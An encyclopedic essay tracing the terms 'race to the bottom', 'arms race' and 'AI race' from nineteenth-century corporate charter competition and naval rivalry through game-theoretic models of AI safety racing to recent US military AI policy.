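# The history and meanings of "AI race", "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom"

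## Races to the bottom and arms races before AI

"AI race", "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom" are common, loosely used names for competition over artificial intelligence. An AI race can mean companies competing to build and sell the most capable models first, or states competing for leadership in the technology. An AI arms race, strictly, is competition between armed forces, though journalists and politicians also apply the term to companies and to countries in general. A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers its standards because the others do, leaving all with lower standards than they would choose together. When people apply the term to AI developers, they usually mean safety standards.

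| Sense | Who competes | For what | What may be sacrificed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company race | AI developers | Customers, investment, staff, the most capable model | Time for testing, profits |
| National race | States, above all the United States and China | Economic and technological leadership | Open trade and research, domestic regulation |
| Military AI arms race | Armed forces | Advantage in weapons, targeting and command | Public money, human control, stability in a crisis |
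| Race to the bottom among governments | States or provinces | Firms, investment, tax revenue | Protection for workers, shareholders or the public |
| Race to the bottom on safety | AI developers | Speed to market | Precautions that each would keep if the others did |

The rows overlap, since a government that loosens its rules to keep AI firms at home is taking part in a national race and perhaps also in a race to the bottom. The two older terms developed separately, "race to the bottom" in American company law and "arms race" in the rivalry of great powers. Each came with its own theory of why competitors end up with an outcome they would rather avoid.

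### The trade in company charters

For much of the nineteenth century, American states restricted the corporations they chartered. New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. States commonly limited how much a corporation could borrow, and often how many years it could exist. They also barred corporations from holding shares in other corporations, which ruled out holding companies.

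*Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (Brandeis, 1933) is the best-known account of how those limits disappeared. Brandeis was dissenting from the Supreme Court's decision in Liggett v. Lee, which struck down part of a Florida tax on chain stores. He argued that a state could tax corporate chains more heavily than small shopkeepers, and reviewed some forty years of company law to explain why Florida might want to.

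New Jersey moved first by giving corporations a general power to own one another's shares, without conditions from 1893, and by letting companies take out a New Jersey charter while doing all their business elsewhere. The state could then sell charters, collecting revenue from firms that would never build a factory there, and a promoter in Manhattan could have the more permissive law without moving.

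New York loosened its corporation law in stages. In 1890, after businesses had begun to move their charters to New Jersey, legislators removed the cap on capital and let corporations own shares in one another in some cases. In 1892 the governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on the New Jersey act, because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. The legislature loosened the general law again later that year, but companies kept leaving. In the first seven months of 1899 promoters organised 1,336 corporations under New Jersey law, with authorised capital of more than $2 billion, and New York's comptroller complained that few of the new companies appeared on his tax list. New York revised its law once more in 1901, and Massachusetts followed in 1903. All seven of the largest trusts in 1904 had New Jersey charters.

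Delaware and Maine modeled their laws on New Jersey's and charged lower fees, while Arizona and South Dakota charged no annual tax. This undercutting had a limit, because the cheap charters attracted so many dubious companies that investors became wary of any firm from Arizona or South Dakota, and incorporators then avoided both states. This point appears in a footnote to the dissent, but forty years later it became the main objection to the idea of a race to the bottom.

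Later writers drew most on Brandeis's explanation of why the big industrial states gave up their restrictions on corporations. He thought their legislators had not changed their minds about the restrictions but had concluded that it was futile to insist on them, since any firm could avoid local law by getting a charter elsewhere, and a state that held out would also lose the revenue. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote.

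Popular accounts often credit him with the phrase "race to the bottom", but he did not write it. He was worried about the size of corporations, which is not the main concern of most people who now cite him. By the figures he used, 200 corporations directly controlled about a quarter of the national wealth. Still, his history is unusually good evidence for the mechanism, because New York's concessions have dates and, in the General Electric case, a stated reason. It can't show whether the old limits were worth keeping, and someone who thinks large corporations are efficient could read the same events as states abandoning bad law.

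### Cary, Winter and the "race to the top"

New Jersey tightened its corporate law in 1913 under Governor Woodrow Wilson, and Delaware took over the business of chartering companies. By January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had Delaware charters. In 1974, William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator, attacked states' competition for charters in the *Yale Law Journal* as a "race for the bottom". The now-standard wording, "race to the bottom", had appeared in the title of a law review article by 1978 (Murdock, *Delaware*).

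*Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000) sets out the steps of Cary's argument. Delaware depended on charter business, which brought in roughly a quarter of the state's revenue. Managers, rather than shareholders, decide where a company incorporates, so a state that wants the fees will write laws that managers like, such as generous rules on covering directors' legal costs, and its judges will tend to favor managers too. If another state offers managers something better, Delaware will match it. This leaves shareholders with weaker protection against the people who run their company. Cary proposed a federal minimum standard that no state could undercut.

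Ralph Winter, then a law professor and later a federal judge, replied in 1977. He argued that if Delaware law did let managers enrich themselves, investors would notice and pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would have to raise capital on worse terms than their competitors, which would reduce their profits and push their share prices down further. A low share price makes a takeover more likely, and the buyer can dismiss the managers and move the charter to a better state. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have reason to choose law that investors like. Winter's argument develops the idea in the Arizona footnote into a theory, and it holds only if investors take the details of company law into account when they price shares.

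Textbooks present the exchange between Cary and Winter as race to the bottom against race to the top. In 2009 the law professor Ahdieh showed in *Trapped in a Metaphor* that this misrepresents Winter, whose 1977 article did not claim there was a race to the top. Winter used the phrase in 1982, writing that there would be one "as long as Delaware is competing", but by 1989 he had backed away from it. He was by then far surer that Cary was wrong than that he himself was right, and he suggested "a leisurely walk" instead. The phrase is still used, and now means competition that raises standards because those who choose between the competitors reward higher standards. AI companies have since applied it to their own safety policies.

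More fundamentally, Ahdieh argued that the metaphor had merged two competitions into one. States compete for charters by pleasing managers, while managers compete for capital by pleasing shareholders. Winter accepted nearly everything Cary said about the states and based his reply entirely on the competition among managers. Later scholars left out the managers and concluded that states compete to please shareholders, which neither Cary nor Winter had shown. In Ahdieh's account, competition between states has no inherent direction, because it gives managers what they want, and whether that helps or hurts shareholders depends on how well the capital markets work.

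Cary and Winter make opposite predictions because Cary assumes that a manager spending other people's money picks the winner, while Winter assumes that a well-informed investor does. Anyone who predicts a race to the top or the bottom, in company law or elsewhere, needs to say who picks the winner and what information that person has.

There is also some doubt about whether the modern race took place. Loewenstein pointed out that a state serious about taking business from Delaware would have built a specialist business court to rival Delaware's, which heard about 500 business cases a year and decided them quickly. By 2000, New York and a few other states had only experimented with such courts. Most states earn little from charters and care much more about where firms operate. Roe (2003) argued in *Delaware's Competition* that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government,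 which can take over any issue that becomes important enough. The evidence for the standard example of a race to the bottom therefore looks strong for the 1890s but rather weak for the period when the phrase was coined.

### Labour standards

The same reasoning about workers is older than the phrase. The preamble to the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* states that a country's failure to treat its workers humanely stands "in the way of other nations" that want to do better. The text goes back to the Versailles peace treaty of 1919, according to Oxford Public International Law. The problem it describes differs slightly from what happened to New York. Standards fail to rise, even if they don't fall, because a country that improves them alone puts its own producers at a disadvantage. The remedy is a common floor, as Cary also wanted.

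The exact phrase was applied to labour much later, and its first use there is hard to date. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the theory became popular in the late 1990s, during debates over free trade. By 2002 the economist Joseph Stiglitz was using the full phrase, in a line the Cato Institute quotes to rebut: "globalization has become a race to the bottom". Some critics of globalisation were concerned with more than competition between governments. Anner (2015), in *Stopping the Race to the Bottom*, a report on Asian supply chains, blames freer trade together with the growth of supply chains controlled by multinational companies. In these supply chains, much of the pressure on wages can come from a powerful buyer, regardless of local law.

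The Cato Institute answers that wages have risen, jobs have become safer, child labour has declined, and companies invest mostly in relatively wealthy countries. The investment pattern is a real problem for the theory. The other trends are weaker evidence against it, because standards can rise everywhere and still be lower than countries would choose together, as the 1919 preamble describes. To identify a race, researchers have to check whether countries react to each other.

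Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, ran that check on 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. Their measure was an index by the political scientists Layna Mosley and Saika Uno, which covers 37 kinds of violation of collective rights, such as the rights to join a union, to bargain and to strike. Of the 37, 21 concern what the law allows and the rest concern what happens in practice. The core of the model is one equation:

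L(i,t) = b(i) + ρ · Σ w(j,t) · L(j,t) + β · X(i,t) + e(i,t)

Here L(i,t) is the level of labour rights in country i in year t. The sum runs over every other country j, and the weight w is that country's share of the others' total GDP, which assumes that governments watch big economies more closely than small ones. X contains influences such as income, growth and openness to trade, b(i) is a constant for each country, and e is the error term. The coefficient ρ measures how a country responds to changes in labour rights elsewhere. It is zero if countries ignore one another and positive if a cut elsewhere leads to a cut at home.

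Estimating ρ is difficult because countries react to each other, and an ordinary regression can't separate, for example, Thailand's reaction to Vietnam from Vietnam's reaction to Thailand. The economists dealt with this by predicting each country's standards from its earlier standards and from features such as national income, which affect a country's own standards but do not depend on its neighbour's.

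They found a positive ρ. With other countries weighted by GDP, a fall of one standard deviation in their standards led a country to lower its own by 3.8%. The effect appeared mainly in practice and much less in written law, which suggests that governments keep good laws but fail to enforce them. It was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. The journal version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries over 17 years. It also finds competition among developed countries, but again finds it strongest among developing countries with weak standards.

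A positive ρ is just as compatible with a race to the top, in which workers see better treatment abroad and demand it at home. Davies and Vadlamannati infer a race to the bottom because both laws and practices got worse over the period. The effect is modest, and the index leaves out minimum wages and working conditions, which are what many people mean by labour standards. The economists also acknowledge that some enforcement may have been weak because governments could not enforce their laws.

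Other results are mixed. Mosley and Uno, using their own index, found weaker collective rights in countries more open to trade but stronger rights where there was more foreign direct investment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments must sacrifice rights to attract investors. Economists disagree about whether strict standards deter investors at all. The answer may not matter, because, as Davies and Vadlamannati note, a race can happen as long as politicians believe that they do. Theoretical results are mixed too. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren, 2023) models global supply chains and reaches two contrasting results, one of which is that each country chooses stricter standards with globalisation than without it. On balance, the evidence supports some downward pressure, mostly on enforcement and mostly among countries where protection was already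 weak, but not a general collapse in standards.

### Arms races

An arms race is a build-up of military power by rival states in response to one another. The standard definition, given by the political scientist Samuel Huntington in 1958, is a progressive, competitive increase in armaments in peacetime by two states or coalitions, arising from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". This excludes states that arm steadily for their own reasons and states already at war. Huntington also distinguished races for more weapons from races for better ones, and thought races for more weapons were more likely to end in war.

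His definition fits the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. A German law of 1900 set a target of 38 battleships. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it devalued every existing fleet. That included Britain's own, which made it easier for Germany to catch up. In 1909 the British Admiralty asked for six new battleships, and ministers who wanted to save money offered four. After a public scare about German shipbuilding, the government ordered eight.

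The nuclear race followed the same pattern on a larger scale. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s and the Soviet one at around 40,000 in the 1980s. Fear could drive spending even when it was mistaken. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to fire.

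The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had put the logic into a pair of equations between the world wars:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The two sides' levels of armament are x and y. Each side arms faster the more the other has (k and l), slows down as its own burden grows (a and b), and has a fixed grievance or ambition (g and h). The build-up can level off unless reaction outweighs fatigue, meaning that kl is greater than ab. Like ρ in the labour study, k measures how strongly one party responds to another.

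Apart from that resemblance, the two kinds of race mostly differ. An arms race drives up spending, while a race to the bottom lowers standards. States in an arms race want strength relative to an enemy, and their own taxpayers pay for it. Competitors in a race to the bottom are instead trying to attract someone, such as a manager choosing a corporate charter or a firm choosing a country, and the loss falls largely on people who have no say in the choice. The remedies differ accordingly. A shared minimum standard deals with a race to the bottom, whereas rivals in an arms race need upper limits and a way to check that the other side keeps to them.

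An arms race can also lower standards through time pressure, even without a rival's lax standards to match. The Soviet government built its plutonium plant at Mayak in a hurry to end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Because officials were short of time, in the years around 1950 the plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, where villagers downstream drew their water.

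## How "racing dynamics" became a term in AI strategy

The hurry at Mayak is close to what people in AI strategy now call "racing dynamics", the pressure on a developer to put speed before safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. Early talk of an AI race included little of this worry. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, about the ten-year programme Japan's government had begun the year before to build a new kind of intelligent computer. They saw a race between nations, feared that Japan would take the lead in computing, and urged the United States to respond with a large effort of its own.

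Vinge (1993), who expected machines to surpass humans altogether, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that work on superhuman AI would continue even if every government were terrified of it. He thought each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. Vinge gave each point only a sentence or two and offered no evidence, but much of the later literature elaborates on them.

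Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) treated the problem as one of arms control. In an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, machines that can design better machines quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Some writers wanted regulation to slow AI down. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, much as New Jersey had defeated New York's corporation law. Sceptics also pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation, and Shulman asked how far that comparison holds.

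Shulman (2011) gave three differences from the nuclear case. A small lead in research could turn into a massive military advantage, the research itself could cause a catastrophe by accident, and a treaty would be harder to verify and enforce. States would therefore have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to agree. Shulman called the competition an "AI arms race" while noting that the threat was not mainly about using AI in warfare. This usage differs greatly from Huntington's definition, and it persisted. *AI arms race*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines the term without mentioning armies, as several parties trying to be the first to develop machine intelligence.

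### The 2013 model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the worry using game theory. They called their subject an "AI arms race" and its outcome a "race to the bottom".

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety cancels one unit of capability. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

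A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ reflects how much skill matters compared with taking risks. At µ = 1, the value used below, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

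Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium under each of three states of knowledge. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Take first the case where no team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each win that it takes from a rival is worth se, the difference between s for its own project and s(1 − e) for the rival's. Against that, the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, which costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

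se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

With two teams and e = µ = 1, this gives s = 0.5 and a 0.50 probability of disaster. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the probability rises to 0.80.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two teams matter. To overtake a leader whose capability is greater by Δ, the runner-up has to set its own safety below s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety. Overtaking is therefore worth less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader is secure as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so it sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With two teams and µ = 1, the average lead is 1/3, so at e = 1 the leader's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 0.67.

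In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability, and it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. For two teams at full enmity that is half its capability. The stronger team wins, and the stronger of two averages 2/3, which again makes the average safety 1/3 and the risk 0.67. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster at µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity e | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
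| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

More teams and more enmity generally raise the risk in this model, though at high µ extra teams can lower it if each knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning carefully, so it takes fewer precautions. Strong teams don't make up for this by taking more care. In the example with two teams and full enmity, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.5, the same as teams with no information. When all capabilities are public, the leader can choose a higher level than that if its lead is above one half, but this happens only a quarter of the time. In a close race, the leader has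 to cut precautions to stay in front.

Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the setting. If skill matters much more, for example µ = 4 with two hostile teams, the risk is 0 when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, 0.08 when they know only their own, and 0.23 when they know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities are enough to create danger.

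The result conflicts only partly with the usual arms control advice to let rivals inspect one another, because the model has no agreements to verify, and knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing how careful it is. Armstrong and colleagues conceded that secrecy could make it harder to build trust. They defended the odd assumption that a team might not know its own capability by pointing out that in 2013 nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That defence is weaker in 2026, when developers can compare one another's released models. The figures in the table aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e.

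The 2013 model also changed the meaning of "race to the bottom". In Cary's argument about charters, governments weaken rules that protect other people in order to attract firms. In the model, developers reduce their own precautions, and nobody chooses among them because the fastest team wins automatically. The model has no counterpart to the investors in Winter's reply to Cary, so it could not produce a race to the top.

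### How the wording spread

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much larger readership under the name "race dynamic". *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 set of notes for an online reading group, summarises the passage as saying that if several projects are close to building AI and the first will benefit greatly, all sides might sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. The notes also point out a gap in the book's description, which treats precautions as if they only reduced performance. If that were true, no team would take any, even without rivals. A team that wants to win something worth having will keep some precautions, so competition may only push safety below the level the teams would like.

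Bostrom used the term "racing dynamic" in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 article that also refers to a "risk race to the bottom". The article explains more concretely how a close race does harm. Suppose a method for controlling an AI can only be finished once the AI itself works, and takes another six months. A developer with a long lead can stop to finish it, but one with a short lead would be overtaken by a less careful developer. A safety measure that makes the AI run a hundred times slower creates the same problem. Bostrom thought openness would make both problems worse, because publishing code and research reduces developers' leads. He also thought openness would make it harder for one small group to monopolise advanced AI. Elon Musk had given much the same reason for founding OpenAI.

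The concern appeared in statements of principle at about this time. Researchers drew up the Asilomar AI Principles at a 2017 conference in California. One principle calls for developers to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Another opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which separates two things that Shulman's usage had combined. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a "competitive race" with no time for precautions. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In July of that year, Zwetsloot (2018) used "Race Dynamics" as a heading in a reading list on AI and international security, right after the readings on arms control.

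*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gives the careful version of the argument as it applies to companies. A company that spends less on safety gets ahead of its rivals, which gives them a reason to spend less too. Once they have all done so, they are in roughly the same positions as they would have been anyway, but their products are riskier. This is a collective action problem, because every company would do better if all took care, yet each has a reason not to.

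Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, legal liability and customers had made drug companies pay for their failures, which raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI because few laws were aimed at it, buyers could not judge the safety of a neural network, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

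The 2019 paper acknowledges that being first may not be worth much, which would weaken its argument. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that late entrants often do better. AI development may also be a perpetual race with no finish line, though such a race still rewards speed if the leaders are close. The paper therefore analyzes pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, without predicting that they will happen.

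By 2025 the term was a section heading in a textbook on AI safety. In the "Race Dynamics" section of the chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) repeat the 2019 argument, including the comparison with drug companies. They state the premise less tentatively, writing that AI development increasingly resembles a "winner-take-all" contest. A footnote in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which also builds on the 2013 model, explains a preference for "TAI competition" (TAI stands for transformative AI) over "race", out of concern that talk of a race encourages one.

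### Do safety and speed really conflict?

Miles Brundage, second author of the 2019 paper, had been an early critic of the 2013 model. In comments in the 2015 reading-group notes, he accepted that AI was already in an arms race, since he thought arms races were everywhere in a capitalist economy, but he doubted that the model described it well. He thought customers might reward companies that behave responsibly, and many researchers seemed to him to care about safety for its own sake. If the field moved towards systems that work with people over long periods, safety work might make the product better, and the conflict between safety and capability would largely disappear.

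One member of the reading group answered that strategists should concentrate on cases where incentives don't already favour safety, since the others need no help. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show how common the bad cases are. A footnote to the paper that Brundage later co-wrote gives a better answer. Safety work may well speed up development somewhat, but the argument only requires that it adds less speed than other things the same money could buy. A company under pressure will then still move money away from it. Brundage's point about customers has the same limit as Winter's point about investors, because people can only reward the safety they can observe. His remaining objection is about the size of the conflict between safety and speed, which the 2013 model probably exaggerates by assuming that every unit of safety takes away a unit of speed.

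### Katja Grace's Trojan horse

"Arms race" has also become a common answer to why people are still building superintelligence despite its dangers. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, begins with students who ask this after learning the case for extinction risk. The essay notes that the usual reply is that AGI is an arms race.

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, thinks people who call AI development a race are confusing what companies and governments are doing with what is in their interest. They are plainly hurrying, but that doesn't mean hurrying is best for them, even if they care only about themselves. She compares the situation to a Trojan horse race, in which several cities hurry to drag in wooden horses before their enemies can, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A neighbor's effort doesn't give a city a reason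 to want the biggest horse. Grace is concerned that people use the word "race" to justify imposing serious risks on others, and to justify giving up on negotiation because they assume the other side will never stop.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), of the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, offer a partial reply in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, and the probability of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. In Grace's analogy, if soldiers from the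 neighbours' horse will sack your city anyway, you lose less by pulling in your own horse.

This shows that racing can be rational for a firm that takes its rivals' behaviour as fixed. It doesn't support the assumption Grace objects to, that a firm can't influence its rivals. In the same model, a firm that credibly commits to slowing down leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because firms spend part of them on safety.

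Their model suggests why the head of an AI company might call for regulation while spending billions on the technology, since rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to keep up. The model is theoretical, though, and assumes that firms see enormous value in being first, a point the 2019 paper treated as uncertain.

### An experiment with paired players

Evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online game in which 338 people, matched in pairs, played rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round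 on, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. These rules create a dilemma only when the maximum is 60% or 90%. Two players who always choose Safe can each expect about 59 units, while two who always choose Unsafe can each expect about 61 at a 10% maximum, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

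Players often chose Unsafe in every group, including the one with the 90% maximum. The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players took no fewer risks with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and their risk preferences, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The results that support the racing story come from later, exploratory analysis. When the players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for an effect of position is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant when the analysis ignores the player's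 opening move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

The finding that people copy a rival's risk-taking is the more convincing, and it resembles the step-by-step lowering of precautions in the 2013 model. But Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the findings are associations, because each move depends on the whole history of the game. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas the models of AI races involve disasters that hit everyone. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment doesn't show how much risk the same people would have taken alone.

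## The race between states and the military arms race, 2015 to 2026

The players in that experiment represented companies. An "AI race" between governments can mean a contest over weapons and military systems or one over leadership in the technology as a whole. Politicians and journalists often conflate the two.

### The 2015 letter and the arms race test

The best-known early warning of an "AI arms race" is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI researchers announced at a conference that July. More than 34,000 people have signed it. The letter concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a set description. It excludes remotely piloted drones because humans choose their targets.

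The signatories thought that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, these need no rare materials, so they expected that every large army could mass-produce them and that terrorists and dictators would soon buy them on the black market. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but did not object to AI research in general. Its signatories also feared that the weapons would turn the public against their field. Part of what they feared has happened, since Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, according to *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

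Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2019 that competition in research and adoption across whole economies "is not really an arms race". She also warned that a military framing could lead to policies that increase the risk of war (quoted in Mecklin, 2019, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*).

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, tested the phrase against Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which is more exact than Huntington's because it includes numbers. Wallace required two or more countries of roughly equal strength to raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. He took growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation as normal, and growth above 10%, sometimes 20 to 25%, as the rate in an arms race.

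Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and strength but failed the one about spending. An outside estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition".

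That argument is weaker in 2026. In April the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million this year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The group would receive 3.6% of the total request of $1.5 trillion, which was 42% larger than the current budget.

Even 42% doesn't settle the matter, because it was only a request. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that most of the group's money depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills. Much of the money would not go to AI as such. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes an official describing a nearly identical sum as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". Wallace's definition also requires a second country whose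 spending jumps because of the rivalry, and an American budget can't show that. But the sums are now large enough that critics can't reject the term on size alone.

### Military dangers without an arms race

Scharre thought the label "arms race" was wrong, but he still considered military competition dangerous. He described it as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. If one army automates decisions to make them faster, its rivals may have to do the same, and all of them may end up with forces that fight faster than political leaders can follow. Automated trading has caused similar trouble in financial markets, where prices can collapse within moments. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but rival armies have no common regulator that could impose a similar safeguard.

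His other worry was a race to the bottom on safety, with armed forces fielding AI before they have finished testing it. His best example is the American programme for the V-22 Osprey aircraft, which, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme was hurrying to meet a funding deadline, though, not to beat a foreign rival. The case shows that a military will skip tests when short of time, but not how much pressure a race would add.

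Scharre advised governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race", since it could encourage other countries to take shortcuts. The Pentagon's current AI strategy goes against that advice. In a memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins", and a passage on software design begins "In the AI arms race". He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

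Hegseth writes in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which Arbel and Tokson take to mean alignment between humans and AI. On that reading, the Pentagon has adopted a policy of trading safety for speed, which earlier writers on racing dynamics feared. The memorandum is evidence of intentions, but it doesn't show whether testing has become worse.

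### How the national race took hold

States are racing for economic and technological leadership, with military power as one of the rewards. In 2017 China's State Council published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world, a remark Scharre recalled in an essay excerpted by CNAS (2019).

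The number of articles in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs that described AI as a contest between countries or companies grew between 2012 and 2019, but their share of the three outlets' AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. Most of the articles used the idea of a contest to explain events, while a growing share used it to call for action or criticised it. In the United States, the people who most often used it to call for action worked in technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

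In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official American body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also devoted a chapter to the risks of AI in warfare and urged the United States to develop testing standards with its allies. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

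The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. It opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and says that America and its allies must win "just like we won the space race".

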